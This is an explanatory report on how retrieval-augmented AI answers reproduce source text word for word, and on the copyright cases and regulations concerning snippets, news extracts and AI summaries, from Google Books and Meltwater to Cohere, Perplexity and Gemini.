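# Controlling verbatim reproduction in retrieval-augmented model outputs

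## How retrieved text gets into an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system fetches documents and adds them to a language model's prompt, the text the model continues. Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, are a familiar example, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists similar features in Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave. Companies also use RAG to answer questions from their own files. Without retrieval, a model has only its weights, the numbers set during training, which contain nothing published after that training.

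Retrieval also puts other people's sentences into the prompt, and the model repeats some of them word for word in its answer. Publishers object because the wording is theirs and because a reader who already has it has less reason to visit the publisher's site. But a system that has to reword everything will sometimes introduce factual errors that copying would probably have avoided. Most work on controlling verbatim copying is meant to reduce it without adding to these errors.

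### From question to citation

Take an invented case. A reader asks why the Tolsay ferry was out of service and what the repairs cost. Among the documents within the system's reach is a story from an imaginary newspaper, the *Tolsay Herald*:

> The Tolsay ferry returned to service on Tuesday after eleven weeks in dry dock, carrying 212 passengers and a brass band. Engineers pulled it from the route in March after finding cracks in both propeller shafts. The operator, Brae Line, said repairs cost £3.4 million, about twice the first estimate, and warned that winter sailings may still be cut.

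*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual procedure as an algorithm. Before any question arrives, an encoder turns each document, or each passage cut from one, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the system encodes it too and scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors. The older alternative is keyword search. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every word that the question and the passage share, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. Keyword search would find the *Herald* story through "Tolsay" and "ferry", while vector search might also find it for someone who had asked about the island boat. Either way, the system adds the few best-scoring passages to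 the question and gives the combined text to the model.

Retrieved text is often much longer than anything a search engine displays. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes what happens when a user asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes several search queries, and the system sends them to Brave Search and adds the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and Billboard, to Claude's prompt. The reader gets the name of a show, but Claude has several complete articles to draw on when it answers.

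Standard RAG does not cite its sources unless a developer adds that step, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers on generating text with evidence. The developer can have the model insert citation markers as it writes from the passages, or have it write first and then search for documents that support each claim. Three quarters of the papers dealt with citations and only 13% with quotations. The evidence cited was usually a whole document (43%) or a paragraph (40%), and seldom a sentence (12%). A typical citation therefore credits a source for a fact but does not show whether the wording is the source's or the model's.

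### Why the passage's own words come out

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, including the retrieved passages. Ordinary prose often repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have already appeared within the preceding 4,000 or so. Many of those must be common words like "the" and "of", so the figure is a poor measure of how often whole phrases repeat, but a model trained on such text still predicts the next token much better by using earlier text.

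Interpretability researchers have found components that copy text from earlier in the prompt. An attention head is a part of the model that, at each position, selects earlier positions and carries information forward from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour: if token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has mentioned Michael Jordan. At the next "Michael", the head favours "Jordan" over "Jackson" or "Faraday". Induction heads work on any content, even random tokens. In the ferry case, once an answer reaches "cracks in both", the only continuation of those words in the prompt is the *Herald*'s. Once an answer starts copying a passage, it can therefore easily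 continue.

Copying words and copying meaning are partly separate operations. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) examined four open models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards. They found some attention heads that copy token by token and others that copy whole words or names as units of meaning. They then disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in one model, Llama-2-7b, by fixing their output at its average value, and prompted the model to repeat a literary sentence. The intact model repeated it exactly. The altered model paraphrased it, keeping the gist but reordering the clauses and dropping the words "not without pleasure". A passage's content can evidently reach an answer without its wording. In an intact model, though, both routes favour the same words when the source is ordinary prose, so there is good reason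 to expect verbatim copying unless something discourages it. The dropped phrase suggests that discouraging it can also lose details.

Godey and Artzi went the other way and made copying easier. They added a component that points at an earlier position in the text and proposes the token found there. The final probability of each token is a weighted average,

p = (1 − λ) · p_model + λ · p_copy,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step, sets how much the copying component counts. Nobody labelled any copying during training. The models learned to use the component anyway, and used it more as documents grew longer. An ordinary model has no such λ. Its copying is spread over many attention heads, which is one reason why a developer who wants less of it cannot simply turn it down.

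### Copying from the prompt and copying from memory

Verbatim text can also reach an answer without appearing in the prompt, through memorization, in which training stores the text in the model's weights. The Copyright Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a training text that nobody supplied in the prompt, the text must exist in some form in the weights. It cites an experiment with Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, Meta's Llama 3 assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and over 90% to each word after that.

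Models memorize training data unevenly. According to the Office's review of the research, memorization becomes more common with larger models, duplicates in the training data, and repeated training on the same example. Meta pointed to a study that put the rate for one model at about 1%. The Office replied that 1% may not be trivial given the scale of the data, which in that case was over 200 million documents. A model can copy text from its prompt without having trained on it, so it could reproduce the *Herald* story perfectly even if the story were an hour old and existed in a single copy.

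Models seem to use different attention heads to answer from supplied text and to answer from memory. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, compared how strongly each head contributed when a model answered from a supplied text and when it answered without one. They used this comparison to identify 100 heads that mostly drew on the prompt, some of them specialized in verbatim copying, and 100 that mostly drew on stored knowledge. In Llama 3.1, removing the first group did the most harm to answers from supplied text, and removing the second did the most harm to answers from memory. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect.

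Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested ways to stop a model from reproducing protected text. They had to simulate memorized and retrieved text separately, by training a model further on the text in the first case and placing the text in the prompt in the second. They class unlearning, which alters the weights so that a model behaves as if it had never trained on a given text, as a remedy for memorization only. It does not stop a model from copying a passage that the system has just fetched. Copying from retrieved text is easier to check for, because a RAG operator can compare the answer with the few passages in the prompt, whereas a check for memorized text has to cover everything the model might have stored.

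An answer can draw on both the retrieved text and the model's memory of its training data. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the fact. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the answer from the prompt, by a median of 19 percentage points, though by only one point in the least affected model. Larger models relied more on memory. These tests concern single facts rather than verbatim copying, so they are indirect evidence here. They suggest that a retrieved passage strongly influences an answer without fully controlling it, and that a sentence missing from the retrieved passages may still have been copied from training data.

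### Kinds of reuse

Verbatim copying reproduces a run of words from a passage unchanged, with or without quotation marks. Near-verbatim copying makes small changes of wording, spelling or spacing, as in "Engineers pulled the ferry from its route in March". An exact quotation is a verbatim copy that has quotation marks and an attribution and is correct to the character. A close paraphrase keeps the passage's content and order and much of its sentence structure while swapping individual words. A free paraphrase starts again from the content, and may select, merge and rearrange. The borders are soft, especially between near-verbatim copying and close paraphrase. Four answers to the ferry question show the range:

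| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Copied | Engineers pulled it from the route in March after finding cracks in both propeller shafts. The operator, Brae Line, said repairs cost £3.4 million, about twice the first estimate. |
| Quoted | The *Tolsay Herald* reported that in March engineers withdrew the ferry "after finding cracks in both propeller shafts". The repairs, by the operator's account, "cost £3.4 million, about twice the first estimate". |
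| Close paraphrase | Engineers took it off the route in March after discovering cracks in both propeller shafts. Brae Line, the operator, said the repairs cost £3.4 million, roughly double the original estimate. |
| Free paraphrase | Damaged propeller shafts put the ferry in dry dock for eleven weeks, and fixing them cost £3.4 million more than planned. |

The copied answer is a single run of 29 words from the *Herald*, not marked as copied. The quoted answer copies 15 words and marks them all as quotation. The close paraphrase never shares more than five words in a row with the passage, but anyone comparing the two would see where it came from. The free paraphrase uses almost none of the *Herald*'s wording, but it gets the overrun wrong. In the passage, £3.4 million is the whole cost, so the overrun was about half that. Every figure in the answer also appears in the passage, so a check for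 matching numbers would miss the error.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) sorts answers by meaning instead of wording. A paraphrased answer conveys exactly the information in the source text it cites. An entailed answer may omit information but adds none, and an abstractive answer may contain uncited claims. The copied answer and the close paraphrase rank equally on this scale because they carry the same information, while the free paraphrase is meant to be entailed but isn't. The scale therefore can't detect copying. Counting shared words can, but it would miss the error about the cost, so controlling both problems takes both measurements.

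### What rights holders and readers want

Copyright law separates facts from the expression that conveys them. In the leading American case, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a Kansas telephone company, Rural, sued a rival publisher, Feist, for copying its telephone listings. Feist's directory contained four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody can own facts, including "news of the day". Others may take the facts from a publication "but not the precise words used to present them". Any system is therefore free to repeat the cracks, the month and the £3.4 million. The *Herald*'s copyright, if it has any in the passage, covers phrasing like the ferry that limped and the seasick brass band.

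Rights holders want answers to carry over as little of their expression as possible. Changing a few words may not satisfy them, because the Copyright Office notes that the right of reproduction also covers non-literal copies that remain substantially similar to the original. They cannot reasonably ask for zero overlap, since an answer about propeller shafts and £3.4 million has to use those words. Wei and colleagues therefore count it against a method if it stops a model from giving facts found in a protected text. Publishers also object to more than copied wording. Sadeddine and colleagues describe creators who receive no payment for material that earns money for someone else, and who may lose the visits that pay for their work. A perfect free paraphrase would solve neither problem. Private document stores raise a similar worry about leakage, because a sentence copied from a personnel file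 or medical record can expose what its owner meant to keep confidential. Sunil and colleagues list leakage among the open concerns for RAG.

Users want the sources to support every claim. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that they preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, largely because they could see where the information came from. Researchers call this property faithfulness and usually score it as the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. The copied answer gets full marks, as copied sentences tend to score well. The free paraphrase gets zero because its only sentence is half wrong. Users also need to be able to check the answer, and Worledge and colleagues explain that exact quotation makes this easier. A reader who finds the quoted words in the source need only make sure that the answer has not taken them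 out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader must also judge whether the rewording is faithful, which in the ferry case means noticing that "more than planned" has changed what the £3.4 million refers to.

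## How much search engines and news aggregators may quote

Search engines and news services showed readers extracts from other people's writing long before any of them composed answers. A search engine puts a snippet, a short extract of the page, beside each link so that users can decide whether to open it. Authors and publishers sued over extracts like these, and the rulings set the norms in place when AI answers arrived. The opinions contain many numbers, but none of them is a safe limit on how much may be quoted.

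### Three lines at a time

Google began scanning library books in 2004. It had indexed more than 20 million by the time the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Anyone could search the full text for free. Google reported how often a search term occurred in each book and displayed up to three snippets containing it.

A snippet was a horizontal strip one eighth of a page high, or three lines on a 24-line page, cut without regard to where sentences began or ended. Google showed at most one snippet per page for a given term, and repeating the search, even from another computer, returned the same three snippets. It permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. The court put the withheld share at about 22% of a book, though the two rules together come to just over 21%. Google showed no snippets for dictionaries,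 cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted, or for any book whose rights holder asked it not to.

Three authors and the Authors Guild sued Google, which relied on fair use, the American rule that excuses some unauthorized copying. Courts applying it weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market.

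The judges thought the purpose of the snippets favoured Google, because the snippets helped searchers decide whether a book was worth getting. In their example, someone who wants to read about Einstein's theories finds a book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, but the snippets show that Einstein is the author's cat.

Google had copied entire books, but in weighing the amount taken, the court looked at how much the public could read. Researchers hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers ran searches on the plaintiffs' books for weeks and never reached 16% of any text, and what they found was mostly scattered fragments. The court remarked that even all of a book's words would be of little use to a reader if they were arranged in alphabetical order. It added that a coherent block of 16% "would raise a very different question".

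The judges accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but held that lost sales count against fair use only if the copy competes significantly with the original. They also expected many of the lost sales to involve facts, which copyright does not protect. For example, a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find 1921 in a snippet and never buy the biography it came from. The court said that Google could lawfully have taken the date from the book and answered the student itself, and that showing the date within three lines of the book's prose made no difference. That reasoning helps anyone who runs a question-answering system, at least where the answer is a bare fact.

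### The first 300 characters

Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, had lost in a New York trial court two years earlier. It charged businesses, non-profits and government agencies thousands of dollars a year to track mentions of chosen keywords. Its software scanned about 162,000 news sites a day and sent subscribers a report each weekday. Each entry gave the headline with a link, the source and usually two verbatim extracts, one of up to 300 characters from the opening of the article and one of about 140 characters around an appearance of a keyword.

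The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative, sued Meltwater over 33 articles. In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.*, Judge Denise Cote (2013) found that Meltwater's extracts probably ranged from 4.5% of an article to slightly over 60%. The percentages varied largely because the articles ran from 75 to 1,321 words, while the extracts stayed about the same size. For an average article of 504 words, the two extracts together would be roughly 15% of the text. Subscribers got more than half of the shortest article, an item about needles in modern pentathlon.

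If the same formula is applied to the invented ferry story from the *Tolsay Herald*, and the passage opens the article, the first 300 characters run from "The Tolsay ferry" to "about twice the first estimate". A reader who wanted to know what went wrong and what it cost would have no reason to open the article.

Meltwater argued that it was a kind of search engine. Cote was willing to assume that search engines use what they copy for a new purpose, because they direct people to the source, but she found that Meltwater worked as a clipping service. One employee had suggested telling customers that an extract "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". The click-through rate for the 33 articles was about 0.08% per extract, and nobody clicked through to 26 of them. Cote conceded that a rate per report might be more informative, but Meltwater had refused to hand over the data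 for it.

The amount taken also counted heavily against Meltwater, mostly because it always copied the lede, the opening of a news story. AP's standards editor explained that the lede is "meant to convey the heart of the story". Google's news alerts did not systematically include the lede, and in AP's samples their extracts averaged about 207 characters, half the length of Meltwater's.

As evidence of market harm, AP could point to competing clipping services that paid to license the kind of extracts Meltwater was taking. One licence defined a snippet as the headline and the first 140 characters. The factual nature of news weighed slightly in Meltwater's favour, but could not outweigh the other factors.

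Meltwater did not dispute that some of what it copied was protected expression, so Cote did not have to decide how short an extract can be and still infringe.

### Eleven words

The European Union's highest court, the European Court of Justice, had faced that question in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring business, scanned newspapers and searched the text for its clients' keywords. The software kept each keyword with the five words before and after it. Infopaq printed these 11-word extracts on cover sheets while preparing summaries of the articles. The court reproduced an unremarkable sample, which concerned "a forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC".

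A newspaper association said that Infopaq needed permission, and the Danish Supreme Court asked the European court whether storing and printing 11 words could count as reproducing part of a work. The European court said that it could if the extract expresses its author's "own intellectual creation", the same test of originality that EU copyright applies to whole works. Copyright does not protect single words, but an author can be creative in choosing and ordering them, and even part of a sentence may show that creativity. The court left it to the Danish judges to decide whether Infopaq's extracts met this test.

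The 11-word length came from Infopaq's software and has no other significance. If the software had searched the *Herald* story for "cracks", it would have kept "route in March after finding cracks in both propeller shafts. The". Those words report facts in an ordinary order, and it is hard to find a creative choice in them, whereas a six-word metaphor might contain one.

The judges were also concerned that Infopaq's extracts could add up to long fragments of an article, because it took one each time a keyword appeared and often searched for several keywords. Google Books prevented this by fixing its snippets and withholding some pages. A system that answers follow-up questions from the same article has the same problem, and a limit on each answer would not solve it.

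According to Fredenslund (2013), in *Denmark*, the Danish Supreme Court ultimately ruled that copyright can protect extracts of no more than 11 words and that Infopaq's use infringed copyright unless the rights holders had consented. Fredenslund worked for a rights holders' organization, but the account fits the European ruling. Maitland Chambers' *Newspaper Licensing Agency & 4 Ors v Meltwater Holding BV & Ors* (2010), a summary of an English case about Meltwater's headlines and extracts, records that the court took its test from the Infopaq case. Cote mentions that Meltwater argued unsuccessfully in Britain that its customers needed no licence of their own.

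Nobody in the Danish case disputed that genuinely independent summaries were lawful without consent. The dispute was about copying.

### "Very short extracts"

Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) gives press publishers a right, in addition to the copyright in individual articles, to control how online services such as search engines and news aggregators use their publications. The right does not cover links, reported facts, private use by individuals, or "individual words or very short extracts of a press publication" (as reproduced in IPPT's *Article 15*).

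The directive gives no length for a very short extract. Its preamble explains that such extracts may not undermine what publishers invest in producing news. The same paragraph then warns against reading the exclusion so generously that the right loses its effect. Member states had to turn this into national law, and Wolters Kluwer's *Taking freedom of information seriously*, a post on the company's copyright blog, compares what several of them did:

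| Country | What falls outside the publisher's right |
|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands | Very short extracts, in essentially the directive's own words |
| France | Very short extracts, unless they undermine the right, in particular by replacing the publication or sparing readers the need to consult it |
| Spain | Extracts that are very short or insignificant in both quantity and quality, and that neither harm publishers' investments nor undermine the right |
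| Finland (draft bill) | No express exclusion. The right covers any substantial part, and repeated, systematic use of smaller parts may count |

Under the French rule, whether an extract is "very short" depends partly on whether it substitutes for the article. A 20-word extract could therefore be free to use if it introduces a long investigation but require a licence if it gives a football result. A French parliamentary report went further and suggested that the right might cover sufficiently informative headlines.

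The Wolters Kluwer post objects to all this, arguing that a preamble is not binding and cannot narrow the article it introduces. It also argues that users need enough text to understand what a link leads to, and that on the French reading the only safe extracts would tell them almost nothing. It adds that this kind of right does not require originality, so a narrow exclusion could give publishers control over plain facts. A technology trade association funded the research, but the argument about preambles is still strong because it rests on the European court's own case law.

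The CJEU first interpreted Article 15 on 12 May 2026, in *Meta v. AGCOM*, according to Di Giorgi (2026). Meta had challenged an Italian scheme for paying publishers. The court's press release, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), announced that countries may entitle publishers to fair remuneration when they authorize online use. The dispute was over payment, so it did not depend on how short an extract must be to fall outside Article 15.

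### Why no word count follows

The idea that copying up to 10% of a work is safe is a legal urban legend with no basis in US law, according to the lawyer's site Mass Law Blog. Cote's survey of earlier cases supports this, since one court counted copying 8% of a student film against the copier, while judges in other cases accepted copying of 4.3% and up to 8%. In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected a fair use defence for copying about 300 words because they were the heart of the book they came from.

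Courts held that Google Books snippets were fair use and Meltwater's extracts were not, although the amounts of text were similar. Google's three snippets of three lines come to roughly 500 characters, and Meltwater sent about 440. But that much text is a tiny part of a book and can be a large part of a news item. Google's snippets appeared wherever the search term did, whereas Meltwater always took the part of the story that journalists write to sum it up. AP was already selling extracts of that sort, while the licences that the book authors pointed to let people read far more than a snippet. Meltwater linked to every article, but the links did little to help its defence because hardly anyone used them.

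All of these differences affect whether the reader still needs the original. The Second Circuit said length matters for the same reason, because copying more of a work, or a more important part of it, makes the copy more likely to compete with the original. Length is therefore only evidence of substitution, and it is weak evidence when the work is short or the reader wants one thing from it, such as a recipe that takes up three lines of a cookbook.

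On this test a retrieval system looks worse than Google Books did, because it selects passages that answer the question. The copied ferry answer has only 29 words, yet it contains everything the reader asked for. The Second Circuit similarly contrasted Google Books with ringtones, which sellers cut from the best-loved part of a song. In the system's favour, the ferry reader mostly wants facts, which the court would have let Google supply. Lawsuits over AI answers have begun to test how far this reasoning extends. Developers who give their models a word limit have to choose the number themselves.

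Rewording is not a complete defence. Cote cites *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), in which the Second Circuit ruled against a company that sold abstracts of news articles. On average the abstracts used two thirds of the protectable material and kept the same structure and organization of facts. Rewording can also introduce errors. The Google Books judges suggested that writers may reasonably need to quote factual works, "lest a change of expression unwittingly alter the facts". The free paraphrase of the ferry story made this kind of mistake when it turned the whole repair bill into an overrun.

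### Settings that publishers control

Where the law sets no numerical limit on quotation, a publisher can sometimes set one. An older control, the robots.txt file, tells cooperating crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of a website to stay out of. Meltwater argued that AP had in effect licensed the copying by not requiring the sites that carried its stories to use the file. Cote rejected this argument because it would have made owners responsible for preventing unauthorized copying, and because Meltwater had no evidence that the file could specify which uses an owner allows or how much copying.

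Google's snippet settings let site owners specify how much of a page search results may quote. According to Google's documentation for site owners, a page marked "nosnippet" appears in search results without a text extract, and "max-snippet" caps the extract at a chosen number of characters. A value of 0 removes the extract, and −1 leaves the length to Google. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, uses −1 on the page carrying Southern's *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (2026), a report on a new British rule.

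Both settings also apply to AI answers. Google says nosnippet prevents a page's text from being used as direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which gives longer answers, and max-snippet limits how much of the text can be used. This cap applies only to the prompt, so the model could still copy every character it receives. The main drawback is that the same setting controls both AI answers and ordinary search results. A publisher who used nosnippet to stay out of AI Overviews also lost the extract beside its ordinary search link, which gave readers a reason to click.

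In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, issued an order under which a publisher can keep its pages out of AI Overviews and still rank as before in ordinary search results. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) adds that the opt-out also covers AI Mode and Discover, Google's personalized feed on mobile devices. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI results and let them keep their content out of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, and began by testing the setting with a limited number of British sites. The EU had opened an antitrust investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because publishers could not opt out of them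 without losing search ranking.

The British opt-out lets publishers choose whether Google may use their pages in these features. As reported, it does not limit how much an answer may copy from publishers that stay in, so max-snippet is still the only one of these controls that sets a numerical limit.

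## What courts and regulators have said about AI answers

Judges have only begun to apply these rules to answers that a model writes from retrieved text. The EU's highest court had not decided its first such case by late November 2026. In November 2025, a New York judge ruled against the AI company Cohere, but the ruling only allowed the publishers' lawsuit to continue. Both cases involve disputes about more than verbatim copying.

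### The case against Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells the Command family of language models, mostly to businesses. Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, the Atlantic and the Guardian, sued it in February 2025 (Tobitt, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, 2025). Cohere had advertised Command as a way to get the latest news, and the publishers pointed out that its free demonstration opened with a ready-made request to summarize recent technology stories.

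In their joint brief, *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Advance Local Media and the other publishers alleged that Command gave users full copies of articles, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries", which are summaries so close to an article that readers need not open the original. The publishers would probably call the copied answer in the ferry case an excerpt and the close paraphrase a substitutive summary. They also alleged that Command delivered some articles within hours of publication and others from behind paywalls.

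Those answers came from RAG. When asked for a particular article with retrieval off, Command often made one up and put the publisher's name on it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025).

Cohere asked the court to dismiss some of the claims but did not contest those about the most obvious copying:

| Claim | Did Cohere ask the court to dismiss it? |
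|---|---|
| Copying articles to train the models | No |
| Copying articles from websites to answer questions in real time | No |
| Giving users full copies and long excerpts | No |
| Giving users substitutive summaries | Yes |
| Responsibility for infringement by users | Yes |
| Putting publishers' trademarks on invented articles | Yes |

News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, noted that Cohere's motion did not challenge the training and crawling claims. Cohere did not concede those claims by leaving them out, and it can still contest all the claims later.

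Judge Colleen McMahon denied Cohere's motion to dismiss in full. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. Cohere argued that many of Command's summaries put the facts into "new and original sentences", and that any expression they copied was too little to infringe. McMahon agreed that copyright does not protect facts, so she compared only the original elements of the publishers' presentation.

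The publishers had attached 75 sample answers, totaling 125 pages. They said that 50 contained verbatim copying and that the other 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. They also complained that Command imitated the "organization, writing style, and punctuation" of their articles. Cohere replied that its summaries differed from the originals in tone, style, length and sentence structure, but McMahon found that some were nearly identical and copied several paragraphs in full. She declined to set a minimum amount of protected text that a defendant must copy for a claim to proceed.

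Because every sample included some verbatim copying, McMahon did not have to decide whether a thoroughly reworded summary can infringe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on an AI copyright blog, calls Cohere's argument almost frivolous in light of the samples, but suggests that Cohere may have had other summaries in mind. Seven months earlier, Judge Sidney Stein of the same court had dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of its articles. Stein later let book authors pursue claims over ChatGPT's plot summaries. His two decisions can be reconciled because a plot is the novelist's invention, unlike the events in a news article.

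### Users, investigators and invented articles

The publishers also wanted to hold Cohere responsible for infringement by its users, which required evidence that users had infringed. The sample answers came from the publishers' own investigators. Cohere objected that the investigators had broken its terms of service to get them, which it said no genuine user would do. McMahon thought the samples were enough to expect that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, would turn up more.

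According to the blog, the objection will probably matter much more at trial. If ordinary use seldom produces infringing answers and only a skilled investigator can extract them, the samples show little about what readers receive. The blog also notes that the judge in the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* gave such samples less weight than examples from normal use. This seems right to me as a matter of evidence, and it gives developers a reason to record how often their systems copy in everyday use.

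McMahon required only that Cohere knew or had "reason to know" of particular infringements. The publishers alleged that Cohere had received cease-and-desist letters, ignored the instructions in their robots.txt files, and chosen not to adopt guardrails against copying. They also alleged that Cohere had built Command to fetch their articles and deliver copies, so McMahon did not accept that it merely sold a tool that somebody might misuse.

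The trademark claim concerned articles that Command had invented and presented under the publishers' names. The publishers said that readers would take these articles for their work. Cohere argued that it had used the names only to refer to the publishers, a defence called nominative fair use. McMahon doubted that this defence would apply but left the question open. She thought confusion was plausible, partly because some of the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies, so readers might assume that Cohere had one too.

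None of this establishes that Cohere infringed anything. McMahon did not rule on fair use, the deciding issue in both the Google Books and Meltwater cases, and she did not have to determine whether the publishers' account was accurate.

### Perplexity and automated answers

Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes answers with links to its sources. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued it in New York in October 2024. They claimed that Perplexity copied their articles when it loaded them into the index it retrieves passages from, and again when its answers repeated or summarized them. They also brought trademark claims over made-up text that Perplexity had credited to their newspapers.

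Perplexity publicly responded that the publishers wanted to own reported facts. That is a fair answer to objections about a chatbot giving a fact such as the ferry's repair bill, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint about copied sentences, and it doesn't explain the copies in the index. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the suit or move it to California. Her ruling concerned where the case belonged, so she did not rule on the answers themselves.

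Other publishers have made similar complaints. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Perplexity in September 2025, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *New York Times* sued in December, and CNN has also sued. In Japan, the newspapers *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi* sued in August 2025.

Perplexity has also argued that it is not liable for responses that its system generates automatically. American courts generally hold someone directly liable for copying only if that person did something deliberate to make the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that when a cable company let customers record programmes on its remote machines, the customer who pressed the button made the recording. On this reasoning, a person who types a question into Perplexity makes any copy that appears in the answer.

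The comparison is imperfect because a cable customer chose the programme, whereas when someone asks about a ferry, Perplexity's system chooses the *Tolsay Herald* and which of its sentences to repeat. The argument would also do little to defend the index, which Perplexity builds before anyone asks a question. Even if a court accepted the argument in full, publishers could still try to hold the company responsible for its users' copying, as they did with Cohere.

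### The Copyright Office on retrieval

The U.S. Copyright Office treats RAG separately from training in its 2025 report on generative AI. A model may train on an article to learn general patterns of language, but a RAG system retrieves the article for its information on the user's question. The system copies the text when storing or fetching it, and may copy it again in the answer.

This affects the first part of the fair use analysis, where courts ask whether the copier has a new, or "transformative", purpose. The Office considers RAG less likely to be transformative when it summarizes or abridges retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it provides links. A link helps someone find the article, as the Google Books judges thought snippets did, while an abridgement partly replaces it.

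The Office also reasons that copying whole works for training may count less heavily against a developer whose guardrails effectively prevent the model from reproducing protected material. The same reasoning could help a RAG operator, though the Office was discussing training.

The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it, but the publishers cited it in their brief against Cohere. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on Ross Intelligence's AI legal-research tool is less useful here. Ross trained the tool on case summaries copied from a rival service, but the tool showed users judges' opinions, not the summaries.

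### Gemini and the dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs ad-funded Hungarian websites. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarize the story. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared that the animals would not adapt. None of these details came from the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

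Like Company sued Google under the press publishers' right in Article 15, not under copyright. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which heard the case in March 2026. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General give independent advice that the judges need not follow. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

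Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training anyway, although publishers can opt out.

The other two questions were about the answers. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the opinion, gives two factors that determine whether a chatbot has infringed the publisher's reproduction right:

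- whether it obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall
- whether its answer only reports the article's facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original

The first factor concerns how the system got the article, so it can matter regardless of how the answer is worded. The second combines two conditions that publishers sometimes treat as one. An answer does not infringe just because it saves the reader a visit, or just because it contains a recognizable phrase if the reader would still need the article. On this test the copied ferry answer looks risky. The close paraphrase is harder to judge, because its content and order come from the *Herald* but much of the wording is ordinary. A correct free paraphrase should be safe even if readers stop clicking through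 to the *Herald*.

Szpunar also considered the separate right to make a publication available to the public. A chatbot would normally infringe that right if its answers about an article systematically contained the article's expression to that same degree, but a single such answer would presumably not be enough.

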